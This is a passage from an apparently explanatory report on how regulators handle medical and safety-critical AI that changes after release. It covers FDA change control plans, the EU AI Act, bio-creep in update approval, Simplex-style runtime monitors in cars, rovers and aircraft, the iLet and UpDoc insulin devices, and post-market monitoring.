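FDA's guidance explicitly includes devices that change automatically among those that can have a plan. It defines automatic changes as those that software implements, and equates them with "continuous learning". The changes it describes range in frequency from annual or rarer, which leave a device "primarily 'locked'", to continuous, "as the device adapts to new data during its use".

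FDA doesn't promise to authorise automatic changes either. In the December 2024 text, it writes only that it "will consider" plans for them. It notes that they add complexity, and that its decision will depend on the device's benefits and risks, the proposed changes and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. All six of the guidance's examples involve changes the manufacturer makes and tests before release.

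The word "automatic" also has two meanings in the guidance. In an appendix, FDA asks whether an update will install itself automatically when nobody is using the device. A manufacturer could train and test a new version for months, then install it this way overnight, and the model would still be frozen between updates. A public summary that mentions automatic changes therefore doesn't show that a device learns in use.

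It is unclear whether any authorised plan allows a device to learn while in use. When the final guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were locked. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* discusses the 2025 version of the guidance and describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". That is accurate, but a plan could in principle permit limited learning.

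### Why few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) adds that 90% of the 43 plans reported a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. About 31 plans (72%) reported all four. The study concerns public reporting, so an element missing from the public summary may still be in the plan that FDA reviewed. Even so, a hospital can't always find out how its device might change.

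Other counts differ. Carvalho found 15 AI devices with a plan up to the end of 2024, while *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 in 2024 alone, out of 168 devices, so the two counts can't both be complete. The sample of 168 also seems to leave out many devices, since Dabek and colleagues' total averages about 265 a year. Even by the highest estimate, 16.7% for 2024, most new AI devices had no plan.

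Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity". They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers had not yet been identified. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) suggests some likely ones. A plan takes extra time and money to prepare and can delay a product's launch, while the savings come later. It also gives reviewers more to assess, sometimes within a deadline that the law doesn't extend. IMDRF suggests that manufacturers worried about delay add a plan when they first apply to change the device, rather than when they first apply to sell it.

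The plan's limits may also discourage manufacturers. A small company may not know what it will want to change in two years, and if it guesses wrong it has to file a new application anyway. If FDA and the manufacturer can't resolve problems with a plan, FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, so the extra work can be wasted. Other manufacturers may have little use for a plan, because their models rarely need retraining or their changes are too small to require an application. The 5.4% figure therefore doesn't show how many devices would benefit from a plan.

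Low uptake among makers of frozen models is weak evidence of how much demand there is from makers of adaptive ones. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, a viewpoint article written when regulators had only announced plans for reform, argues that the older rules cause minor problems for models retrained occasionally and major ones for models that learn in near real time. The guidance helps makers of occasionally retrained models most, although by this argument the older rules caused them only minor problems.

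### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

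Article 43(4) exempts changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, provided that the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. The Act therefore provides for learning in use more directly than FDA's guidance, which only offers to consider it.

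However, the Act gives much less detail about what a provider must write. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define the permitted changes. A provider might describe a range of parameter values and a test for each change, or write only that the model will learn from new patients while its accuracy stays above 90%. The second description would give an assessor little to check. Carvalho makes a similar criticism and notes that Article 96 requires the European Commission to produce guidelines on substantial modification.

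Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no directly equivalent concept. It controls changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and supervision by notified bodies. A change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act might therefore still need a notified body's approval as a change to a medical device. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows how assessors will treat a system that learns within predetermined limits.

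### Canada, the UK, Japan and China

Four other countries differ in how far they allow advance approval:

| Country | Main text | Treatment of planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Health Canada's guidance on machine learning-enabled devices (2025) | A manufacturer can include a PCCP in its licence application |
| UK | Five guiding principles, issued jointly with FDA and Health Canada (2023) | The principles describe a good plan but do not authorise any changes |
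| Japan | Amendment to the medical products law, in force since 2020 | The regulator confirms a change plan, and the manufacturer then notifies it of each planned change |
| China | Guideline on registering AI medical devices (2022) | A major update, such as a new algorithm or retraining that significantly changes performance, needs an application to change the registration |

Japan's scheme took effect more than two years before the US law. China's guideline sorts changes by their size and effect, not by whether the regulator approved them in advance.

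IMDRF's document is meant to bring national approaches closer together. It sets no requirements, and it warns that some countries may not accept plans. Some may also forbid changes that differ between hospitals or patients. A manufacturer that sells one device worldwide might then have to release an update in one country while waiting for approval in another, and support both versions in the meantime. That would make a plan less valuable and may be another reason for the low uptake.

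### How acceptable updates add up to decline

The device can get much worse even if every update passes its test. Suppose a plan allows each new version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last. After ten updates, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 70%. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, in which each new drug may be accepted even if it is slightly worse than the one before.

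Chance causes a separate problem. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing its test, the probability that at least one of twenty passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A manufacturer could reduce this risk by testing each update more strictly. If each test has a 0.25% chance of passing a harmful update, the chance that at least one of twenty harmful updates passes is just under 5%. But the stricter test needs about 2.2 times as many cases to keep the same 80% chance of passing a good update.

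Reusing the test data makes the problem worse. Suppose twenty candidate models are all 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated. If the manufacturer tests them all on the same 1,000 cases, the top scorer will on average score about 1.8 percentage points above its true accuracy. A manufacturer that releases that model may think it has found an improvement. FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

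### Feng and colleagues' simulations

Soon after FDA proposed the plan, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, a manufacturer keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model, and an automatic policy decides which to approve. An update is acceptable if, relative to the version it is compared with, it improves sensitivity or specificity and lowers neither by more than 5 points.

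One study compared simple policies with two stricter ones that limit errors over a series of updates. The stricter policies compare each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Their tests also share an error budget. In the simulations, this budget capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 steps, so each test could use only a small part of it. One of the two policies also added to the budget whenever an update proved to be a real improvement.

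The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version, averaged over 50 runs, in three situations:

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals get better and worse in turn | Retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
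| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with all approved versions, fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| Compare with all approved versions, budget grows with success | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

In the first situation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Comparing only with the latest version let sensitivity fall by about 7 points. In the second situation, the model had improved a great deal, so when proposals were compared only with the first version, they could lose most of the gain and still beat it. The policies that compared each proposal with all approved versions avoided both problems.

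When the manufacturer retrained on growing data, nearly every policy ended at about the same sensitivity, but the strict policies took longer to get there. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 82.5% with an error budget and 92.2% when every update was approved. Patients would have had a worse model while test evidence accumulated. Keeping the first version was by far the worst choice in that situation, so refusing all updates can also harm patients.

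### Does FDA's guidance prevent bio-creep?

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original stops the simple ten-step decline at the margin, but a manufacturer can still lose earlier gains. Suppose a model starts at 80% sensitivity, improves to 90%, and then loses just under 2 points with each update. If both margins are 2 points, six of these updates could lower sensitivity to just above 78% without failing either comparison. Feng and colleagues' rule would stop the decline near 88%, apart from measurement error.

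The guidance allows the stricter rule, since it describes the two comparisons as a minimum. One question in an appendix is how the manufacturer will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version". The guidance also calls for an assessment of cumulative effects, but it doesn't set a limit on the chance of error across a whole series of updates. A manufacturer could include such a limit in its protocol, and a reviewer would have good reason to request one if the plan allows frequent retraining.

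Feng and colleagues' guarantees also depend on fairly stable conditions. In one simulation, the proposed updates were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The policy with a fixed error budget approved fewer than one of these updates per run on average, yet mean sensitivity over the period was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and argues that changing conditions need other methods. The earlier guarantees are therefore weakest under drift, which is one of the main reasons to update a model.

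Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with expert review. Experts could analyse the device thoroughly every couple of years, and the manufacturer could use an automatic policy for quick updates in between. A full review could also reset the error budget, which otherwise forces a choice between lasting protection and fast approval of good updates.

### Planned versions and learning in use

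The plan works well for a sequence of frozen versions. Before releasing a version, the manufacturer can test it on data that its developers haven't seen and reject it if it fails. FDA requires new labelling information and, for a new version, a new device identifier, so a hospital can find out which version produced a result. The manufacturer can also restore the previous version if the new one causes harm.

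None of this requires deterministic output. A plan could cover a language model whose answers vary if the protocol specified enough repeated runs. However, a manufacturer can't use a plan to test changes that its supplier makes without notice.

A device that changes itself after every reading, as the adaptive alarm does, has no natural point for these steps. It could instead keep using a frozen model while training a copy in the background, then test the copy and switch to it at set times. That would fit FDA's plan much better, but the device would then run a series of frozen versions, released by software rather than by people.

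Local learning is also limited by the amount of data. In the monitor example, 1,000 real episodes were enough to show that a small loss of sensitivity was acceptable, but 400 were not. An intensive care unit with two such episodes a day would take 500 days to collect 1,000. If the device learned from each patient during that time, the test results would apply to a model no longer in use.

More harmful updates are also likely to pass the test when each site generates its own. If a manufacturer proposes one harmful update for all hospitals, it has a 5% chance of passing. If devices at 1,000 hospitals each generate their own harmful update, about 50 will pass, although each affects only one hospital.

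For many devices, planned versions may provide most of the benefit of learning. In the Perth simulation, monthly retraining was nearly as good as weekly, and a plan could authorise monthly releases with a test before each one. Such a plan would help much less with a device that must adjust to an individual patient within hours, because the manufacturer could not test each adjustment. FDA would instead have to judge the learning rule and the limits on what it can change.

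## Can fixed limits contain a component that learns?

Engineers can limit what a learning system is able to do, whatever it has learned, instead of testing every adjustment it makes. They call this runtime assurance. The learning component proposes each action, and a simpler, trusted program checks it. If the action is too risky, a trusted backup takes control. The learning component can keep changing because the safety argument depends on the checking program and the backup, which stay fixed.

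### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A safe controller can do less, and may only be able to stop the machine. A safety monitor decides which of them is in control. They repeat the same steps many times a second:

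1. Sensors report the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor works out whether the safe controller could still keep the machine out of danger if this action went ahead.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the action. If not, the safe controller takes over.
5. Once the machine is safely within its limits again, the monitor can return control to the high-performance controller.

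The third step determines when the monitor must intervene. The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, which may be well before anything looks dangerous.

According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running. It therefore suits software that changes. Under the strict approach to test evidence, every new version resets the count of clean tests to zero. With Simplex, the evidence that the machine stays within its limits comes from the monitor and the safe controller, so that evidence remains valid when the other controller changes.

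The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard practice for drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The practice is voluntary unless a regulator relies on it. It lets a developer apply the strictest assurance to the monitor, the switch and the backup, and less strict assurance to the complex function they supervise.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call a similar safeguard a shield. A learner that explores at random may try a dangerous action just because it is untried. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that either removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses or checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) uses a simpler filter that limits how far and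 how fast a simulated F-18 fighter's control surfaces can move, whatever the learned policy proposes. The researchers chose those limits by trial and error, so the filter bounds the commands but is not proof that the aircraft stays safe.

### When a car has to brake

For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, the monitor's rule is short enough to derive. Suppose the car is travelling at speed v. The sensors, the computer and the brakes need a total time τ to respond, and the car covers vτ in that time. It then brakes at a constant rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The learned controller may keep control only while

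gap > vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 10 m during the delay and another 40 m while braking. Above 50 m the learned controller may act freely, and at 50 m the monitor has to brake. At 10 m/s the limit is 15 m, and at 30 m/s it is 105 m.

The learned controller's parameters don't appear in this rule. The car would still stop in time whether the controller was frozen or adaptive, even if it chose its actions at random. For this one hazard, a regulator needs only the monitor and the brakes to be deterministic and fixed.

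The guarantee depends on the numbers in the rule. The calculation assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the learned controller is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the monitor triggers braking, the car needs 56.6 m to stop instead of 50. Wet roads have a larger effect. If they limit braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 m. A monitor still set for 5 m/s² would brake 50 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

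An engineer could set the monitor for wet roads all year, but on dry roads it would then take control 40 m earlier than necessary. The rule also covers only collisions with obstacles ahead. It doesn't stop the learned controller from swerving into another lane, and a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

Similarly, the EU Machinery Regulation requires a machine to stay within its defined task and movement space, whatever it learns. A manufacturer could use a monitor of this kind to meet the movement requirement.

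### A rover in a corridor

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, steered it along a corridor about 20 m long. The monitor used a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone triggered a stop, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

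When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between lidar readings. At top speed the rover would travel 30 cm in that time before it began to slow down. The team set the size of the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They also limited the size of the side zones, because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops.

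### Flight tests on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a test on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. Their system, Guardrails, blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1. The main backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, and Guardrails continually predicts whether the aircraft could still complete it without breaking a limit.

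The team ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break through the limits. In one test, the altitude limits were 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and outside the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in Guardrails' model. Singletary and colleagues' claim that Guardrails satisfied the limits in all tests is therefore slightly too strong. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened further from the floor than necessary.

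A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, but a learned controller might issue rapid combinations of commands that no pilot would. AI agents had flown the same aircraft earlier, with a different safety system. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 such flights in December 2022 and credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, and describes the AI as non-deterministic. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the team sometimes uploaded new software while the aircraft was in the air.

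Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the two pilots on board never had to take control from the AI. In the earlier simulations, however, the agents had no rules against overloading the airframe, and engineers had to add them before the real flights. A safety system protects only against the hazards its designers listed. The flights are good evidence that fixed limits can make frequent updates practical, at least on an experimental aircraft with safety pilots. They are weaker evidence about learning during use, since the reports describe engineers changing the agents between tests.

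### A controller that learned in flight

*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a controller that learned during flight on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet, in 2022 and 2023. The controller began each trial with no information about the aircraft, measured how the jet responded to small movements of the control surfaces, and learned within about a minute to follow commands to pitch or roll.

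The researchers judged 16 of the 21 trials successful. In two of the five failures, the controller had learned a model with inverted parameters, and in one of those its commands were inverted too. All five failures were among the first ten trials, in which the controller learned in separate stages and then stopped learning. The last 11 trials, in which it kept learning throughout, all succeeded, including trials with the landing gear down or the flaps extended. Continuous learning may not have been the reason, because the team had also gained experience by then. Even with no failures in 11 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 24%.

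*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes similarly mixed results from NASA's flights with adaptive neural controls between 2006 and 2008. When control surfaces had faults, results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional rolling oscillations that involved the pilot. Konatala, Müller and colleagues report in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024) that by 2024 the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US national airspace.

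### Faulty monitors, missing backups and repeated switching

Runtime assurance fails if the monitor and the learned controller make the same mistake. The rover's network and its monitor both relied on the lidar. If the lidar failed to detect a glass door, the network might drive the rover towards it and the monitor would not intervene. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case for a Simplex design has to examine, including shared sensors, power supplies, processors and memory. The safety case must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the backup can keep the machine safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate learned components often share faults, and favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

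Some monitors are themselves built from data. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate a monitor that warns test pilots of coming danger. Its warnings are statistical, so it has its own error rate. If a learned controller creates a danger once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one danger in 100, a danger gets through about once in 100,000 hours. But the controller may create different kinds of danger as it learns, and the monitor may miss more of those. The miss rate engineers measured before release may then no longer apply, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

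Timing can also be a problem. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used Simplex to balance a pendulum, which needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds, which barely met the deadline, and a longer test might have revealed a slower one.

There may also be no safe backup. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying and needs room to make a 180-degree turn. Providing several backups can widen the range of recoverable situations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a wheeled robot that chooses among backups as conditions change, using advance calculations of where each one can recover the robot. The choice took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than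 a tenth of the robot's control cycle. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a neural network drove it.

Repeated switching can itself cause harm. Suppose the car's brakes respond in 0.1 s, but the monitor's calculations use a cautious 0.5 s. The monitor takes over when the gap is 50 m. When the car has slowed to 16 m/s, the gap is 33.6 m, which is exactly the limit at that speed. If the car slows any further, the monitor returns control to the learned controller, which may accelerate, and the monitor then has to brake again. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar effect, called chattering, in filters that correct commands near a safety limit. Chattering makes control rougher and wears out moving parts. Engineers can reduce it by requiring a larger gap or a minimum time under the backup before the learned controller regains control, but both remedies keep the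 backup in control for longer.

### Decisions with no physical limit

A monitor can sometimes check a decision even when no stopping distance applies. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A table gives the correct advice for each situation, but such tables can be too large for onboard computers. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce a simplified version of the table, ran it on every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong. The software checks this short list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

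The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the list corrected the rest, so the combination was right on every entry. This gives a stronger guarantee than sampling can, but the network must stay frozen, because further learning might introduce errors that aren't on the list. The method also needs a correct answer for every input in advance, and inputs that fall between the entries need a separate argument.

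Nobody has such a table for diagnosis. If a model reads an X-ray as normal, a monitor can check that the image is sharp and belongs to the right patient, but "normal" and "abnormal" are both permissible answers. To catch a wrong answer, the monitor would have to make the diagnosis itself.

A hospital could instead send the model's least confident readings to a radiologist. Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 10,000 images, and the 1,000 least confident readings include 120 of them. If the radiologist corrects all 120, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.8%. An engineer can calculate the 50 m limit for the car, but the hospital has to measure this improvement, and measure it again if the model learns. Sending every image to a radiologist would be safer still, but it would remove much of the reason for using the model.

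### The iLet keeps adapting to its user

In May 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin system from Beta Bionics that continues to adapt for as long as a patient uses it. It is for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. Its clearance contradicts the common claim that regulators accept only software that stops learning before release.

The user enters only a body weight at the start. Every five minutes the iLet receives a glucose reading from a sensor on the body and decides how much insulin to deliver. The clearance summary from FDA (2023) describes three controllers that run in parallel, and all of them adapt:

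- The basal controller adjusts the continuous background supply to the user's needs.
- The bolus controller adds doses when the background supply isn't enough.
- The meal controller gives a dose when the user announces a meal. The user doesn't count carbohydrates but reports whether the meal has the usual amount, more or less.

When FDA announced the clearance, it said the algorithm "learns over time" how to respond to the user's individual needs. Neither document uses the term machine learning for it, but the iLet is an adaptive system, like the alarm with a running average. FDA cleared this adaptation as part of how the device works, so Beta Bionics does not have to apply again each time an iLet adjusts itself.

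Some of the iLet's limits are fixed. The user's glucose target can be 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL. The background rate can't exceed 11.5 units an hour. An automatic dose in response to the sensor can't exceed 3 units, and a dose for an announced meal can't exceed 24 units.

Unlike the braking rule, these caps don't define a region from which the patient can always recover. They prevent extreme doses, but a small child may need less than 1 unit of background insulin an hour, so the rate could become very dangerous for that child long before it reached the cap. The backup is limited too, because the iLet can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered, which keeps lowering glucose for hours.

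If the glucose sensor stops working, the iLet can continue for a limited time on finger-prick readings, setting the background insulin supply from the user's past needs. This fallback relies on what the iLet has learned, unlike the backup in a Simplex design, which is independent of what the other controller has learned.

FDA therefore needed evidence that the adaptation itself works, which came from a randomised trial of 440 adults and children at 16 US sites. For 13 weeks, some participants used the iLet and others continued their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet than with usual care. Among adults, 43% of iLet users lowered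 their HbA1c by at least half a point, compared with 17% of those on usual care. The comparison was fairly demanding, since 31% of participants already used a partly automated insulin system when the trial began.

According to the clearance summary, the iLet was safe compared with usual care. Two iLet users developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, after their infusion sets, which carry insulin into the body, failed. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a review of four trial reports, found similar improvements in HbA1c and minimal increases in low glucose or adverse events.

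The trial tested one learning rule on several hundred people. Each iLet adapted to its own user, so by the end the devices were all adjusted differently. This is a sensible way to test an adaptive system because it measures how well the rule works for different people instead of how one fixed set of parameters performs.

A trial can still miss rare failures. About 330 people used the iLet, judging by the ratios in which the researchers assigned participants. If the adaptation went badly wrong for one user in 200, there would be about a one in five chance that the trial included no cases. The trial also lasted only thirteen weeks, which is short for a device meant to adapt for life.

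The iLet has advantages that many learning systems lack. It receives a new glucose reading every five minutes, which soon shows whether a dose was too large or too small. It also learns from one person, so a mistake about one user's needs doesn't spread to others. A diagnostic model that learned from thousands of patients, and received each correct answer only after months, would be much harder to justify on the same grounds.

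### UpDoc calculates doses from a clinician's plan

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take but doesn't deliver it.

The company emphasises the AI when it describes its product. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 what it described as the first medical software that FDA has cleared to use large language models that deal directly with patients. The company calls the product an "agentic clinical AI platform".

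FDA mostly describes how the dose is set. Its decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. According to FDA, a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. UpDoc computes its instructions from that plan. The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, adds that patients can report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. By default, an adjustment can't change a dose by more than 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

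FDA required no clinical study. The decision summary marks clinical studies "Not applicable", and the company's summary states that "No clinical testing was performed". UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and relied on its similarity to d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that FDA had already cleared. The contrast with the iLet's 440-person trial suggests that a fixed calculation can greatly reduce the clinical evidence a manufacturer needs. But adaptation may not be the only reason for the difference, because the iLet also delivers insulin automatically to people who depend on it completely.

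The clearance includes a PCCP, and the later changes it allows must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic". The decision summary announces six categories of change but lists five, and the company's summary also has five:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | A different maximum dose that clinicians can set |
| Insulin products | A newly approved insulin |
| Dosing features | Support for adjusting doses to meals |
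| User interface | Instructions in Spanish |
| Ways to enter data | Readings from a new type of glucose sensor |

The company's summary describes new dosing features as more options "within the cleared dosing logic". Every change must pass all of its software tests, and data imported from another source must exactly match manually entered values. None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model, although that could change how UpDoc interprets what patients say.

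### Is the core safe if a language model gathers its inputs?

A deterministic core gives the right dose only if it receives the right facts. Suppose a clinician's plan raises the dose by 10% when the average of three morning readings exceeds 130. A patient's readings are 125, 128 and 115, which average about 123, so the dose should stay the same. If the language model records a spoken "one-fifteen" as 150, the average becomes 134 and the core raises the dose. The core calculates correctly, but it would give the same wrong dose every time it received those numbers.

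The fixed limits may not catch this, because a reading of 150 is plausible and a 10% increase is within the 20% limit. Changes within the limit can also add up, since four successive 20% increases would more than double a dose. The clinician's maximum dose is a firmer limit, but it may be well above what the patient needs on a given day.

Omissions are harder to detect than wrong numbers. In the middle of a long answer about breakfast, a patient might mention feeling shaky. If the model doesn't record this as a symptom, the system won't lock, because the core has no other way to detect it.

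Even a low error rate matters when patients report every day. If the model records one reading in 1,000 wrongly, a patient who reports one reading a day has about a 31% chance of at least one error in a year. Most of these errors would be harmless. Testers would need about 3,000 spoken readings without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000, and the tests would have to include different accents, background noise and patients who correct themselves.

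The model, whose output can vary, may also deliver the answer. According to the company's summary, patients can receive their instructions through the same voice or chat interface. If the core calculates 22 units and the model tells the patient 32, the patient gets the wrong instruction even though the calculation is deterministic. The manufacturer can prevent this by having ordinary software insert the number into a fixed sentence and display it on the screen.

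Similar measures can protect the inputs. UpDoc can receive readings directly from some glucose meters, so the patient does not have to say them aloud. An app can ask about each dangerous symptom separately and calculate a dose only after the patient has answered. It can also show the recorded values and ask the patient to confirm them, although people who see the same screen every morning may soon confirm it without reading.

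The core is still easy to test, and it prevents the language model from introducing a new dosing rule. If a patient gets a wrong dose, an investigator can replay the calculation from the recorded values and see whether the fault was in the core or in the conversation. To find out whether the model recorded the patient's words incorrectly, the investigator must compare those values with the original recording of the conversation.

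## Can monitoring after release stand in for testing before it?

Trials and fixed limits leave some risks unmeasured, such as rare failures that a 13-week trial of the iLet could have missed. Monitoring a product in use may reveal them. In its 2026 discussion paper, FDA considered accepting less pre-release evidence from manufacturers that monitor more closely after release. How much of that evidence monitoring can replace depends on how soon it detects a problem and how much harm has happened by then.

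### The argument for monitoring frozen systems too

In 2019, when FDA first proposed a policy for algorithms that change, the debate was about whether manufacturers should sell only locked algorithms or adaptive ones as well. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued that this distinction misses the central risks of medical AI, which they identified as data drift, concept drift and instability (similar patients may get very different results). All three can affect a locked model. They concluded that regulators should concentrate on continuous monitoring and put less effort into advance plans for changing algorithms.

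There is good evidence that frozen models need monitoring. Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate in 2020 because the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital (Price, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, 2026). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) summarises a study of four models over two and a half years. The models stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. Cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the original data that it didn't train on, predicted their long-term reliability poorly.

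The case against predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is weaker. Monitoring can show that a model has got worse, but someone then has to change the model, and a PCCP sets out how to test that change. Manufacturers can also look for instability before release by giving the model data from pairs of nearly identical patients.

An adaptive system is also harder to monitor than a frozen one, because it may change again before its latest version has produced many results.

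### What FDA's problem reports leave out

US manufacturers must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023.

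Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, dominated the reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. That is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types make up 82%. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe a device is, because FDA's database doesn't record how often people use the device. The glucose meter had 275 reports, many of them about users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient monitoring system had only two, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts.

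Reports about single patients also can't reveal a statistical fault. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 of them have it. The model is badly calibrated, but no individual result is clearly a malfunction, since any one patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI after release, makes the same point about gradual decline in performance, which is not a reportable event.

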